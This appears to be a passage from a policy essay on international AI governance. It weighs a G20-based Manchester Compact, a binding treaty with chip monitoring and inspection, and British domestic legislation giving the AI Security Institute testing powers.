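Most of this resembles the Paris Declaration. The compact's value would depend on details that Britain has yet to settle. The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposals for international standards before the Miami summit in December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that leaders are to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

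The G20 has advantages over the Network. It includes China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and the African Union, and its leaders can ask the FSB or another body for a report and discuss it a year later. But it works by consensus and has no permanent staff, and each host sets its own priorities. The United States reduced the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks for 2026 and put AI under the innovation track, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. A White House official also said Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

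Burnham was therefore likely to avoid any major step in Miami and start with private talks, according to Enikos.gr. He could still seek regular reports from existing bodies, since Washington's stated objection is to new ones. South Korea, another member of the Network, is due to preside over the G20 in 2028 and could keep the subject on the agenda. But in 2009 the G20 had just been through a financial crisis that hurt nearly all its members. The Manchester Compact would have to make monitoring routine before a comparable AI disaster had given every government a reason to want it.

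A new body would also need suitable members. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former G20 negotiator argues that the Basel Committee works because its officials have roughly the same job at home. AI ministries are rare, and those that exist cannot investigate or penalise companies. A G20 committee on AI might bring together a diplomat, a security official and an industry minister, who could agree on a text they had no power to carry out.

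### A binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty can argue that soft law is too weak for the most important duties. A state that promises to hold back a dangerous model may gain a great deal by cheating, and Downs and colleagues found that agreements of this kind need strong penalties. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited large training runs and monitored advanced chips.

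A treaty would also strengthen the legal basis for import bans. A state that blocked AI from an uncertified country could break world trade rules unless it qualified for an exception, such as the one for national security. Treaty members could agree in advance that such bans were lawful between them. For now, a complaint about a ban might never get a final ruling, because the United States has refused to support new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, as The Conversation's *An international body will need to oversee AI regulation* notes.

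The same article argues that major powers are unlikely to create a body to police a technology with military uses, or to agree on what it should do. An American president would usually need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. The US government has opposed giving the UN that role.

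States can also break treaties. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without an inspection system, and secretly expanded its weapons programme. A binding promise to hold back a model would also be hard to trust if nobody could inspect the laboratories. Ho and colleagues note that large AI projects may be easier to track because advanced models need so much computing power, though states may fear that inspectors will learn their secrets.

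Treaties can also use peer review. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, members approve a report on a country by consensus minus one, so the country cannot veto its own assessment. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales by BAE Systems to Saudi Arabia, citing national security. Reviewers criticised Britain and warned that business partners and development banks might look more closely at British companies. They could not reopen the investigation, but Parliament passed a much stronger bribery law in 2010. The treaty gave the reviewers an obligation to cite, but they still needed publicity and the threat of lost business.

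### Domestic law first

Other critics of international soft law think governments should regulate domestically first. The British government has instead chosen to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

Its choice has some logic, because a British law could not reliably secure access to unreleased American models, and strict rules might lead developers to launch elsewhere. Parliament might also have to amend any law it passed now once the G20 had agreed on a standard.

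The history of the Basel Committee is a better argument for acting at home first. In 1987 American and British regulators already had the power to carry out their joint proposal, whereas Britain's AI institute depends on developers' consent. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models sold in Britain without waiting for the G20. It could leave the technical standards to later regulations, so that ministers could adopt whatever the G20 agreed on without another law.
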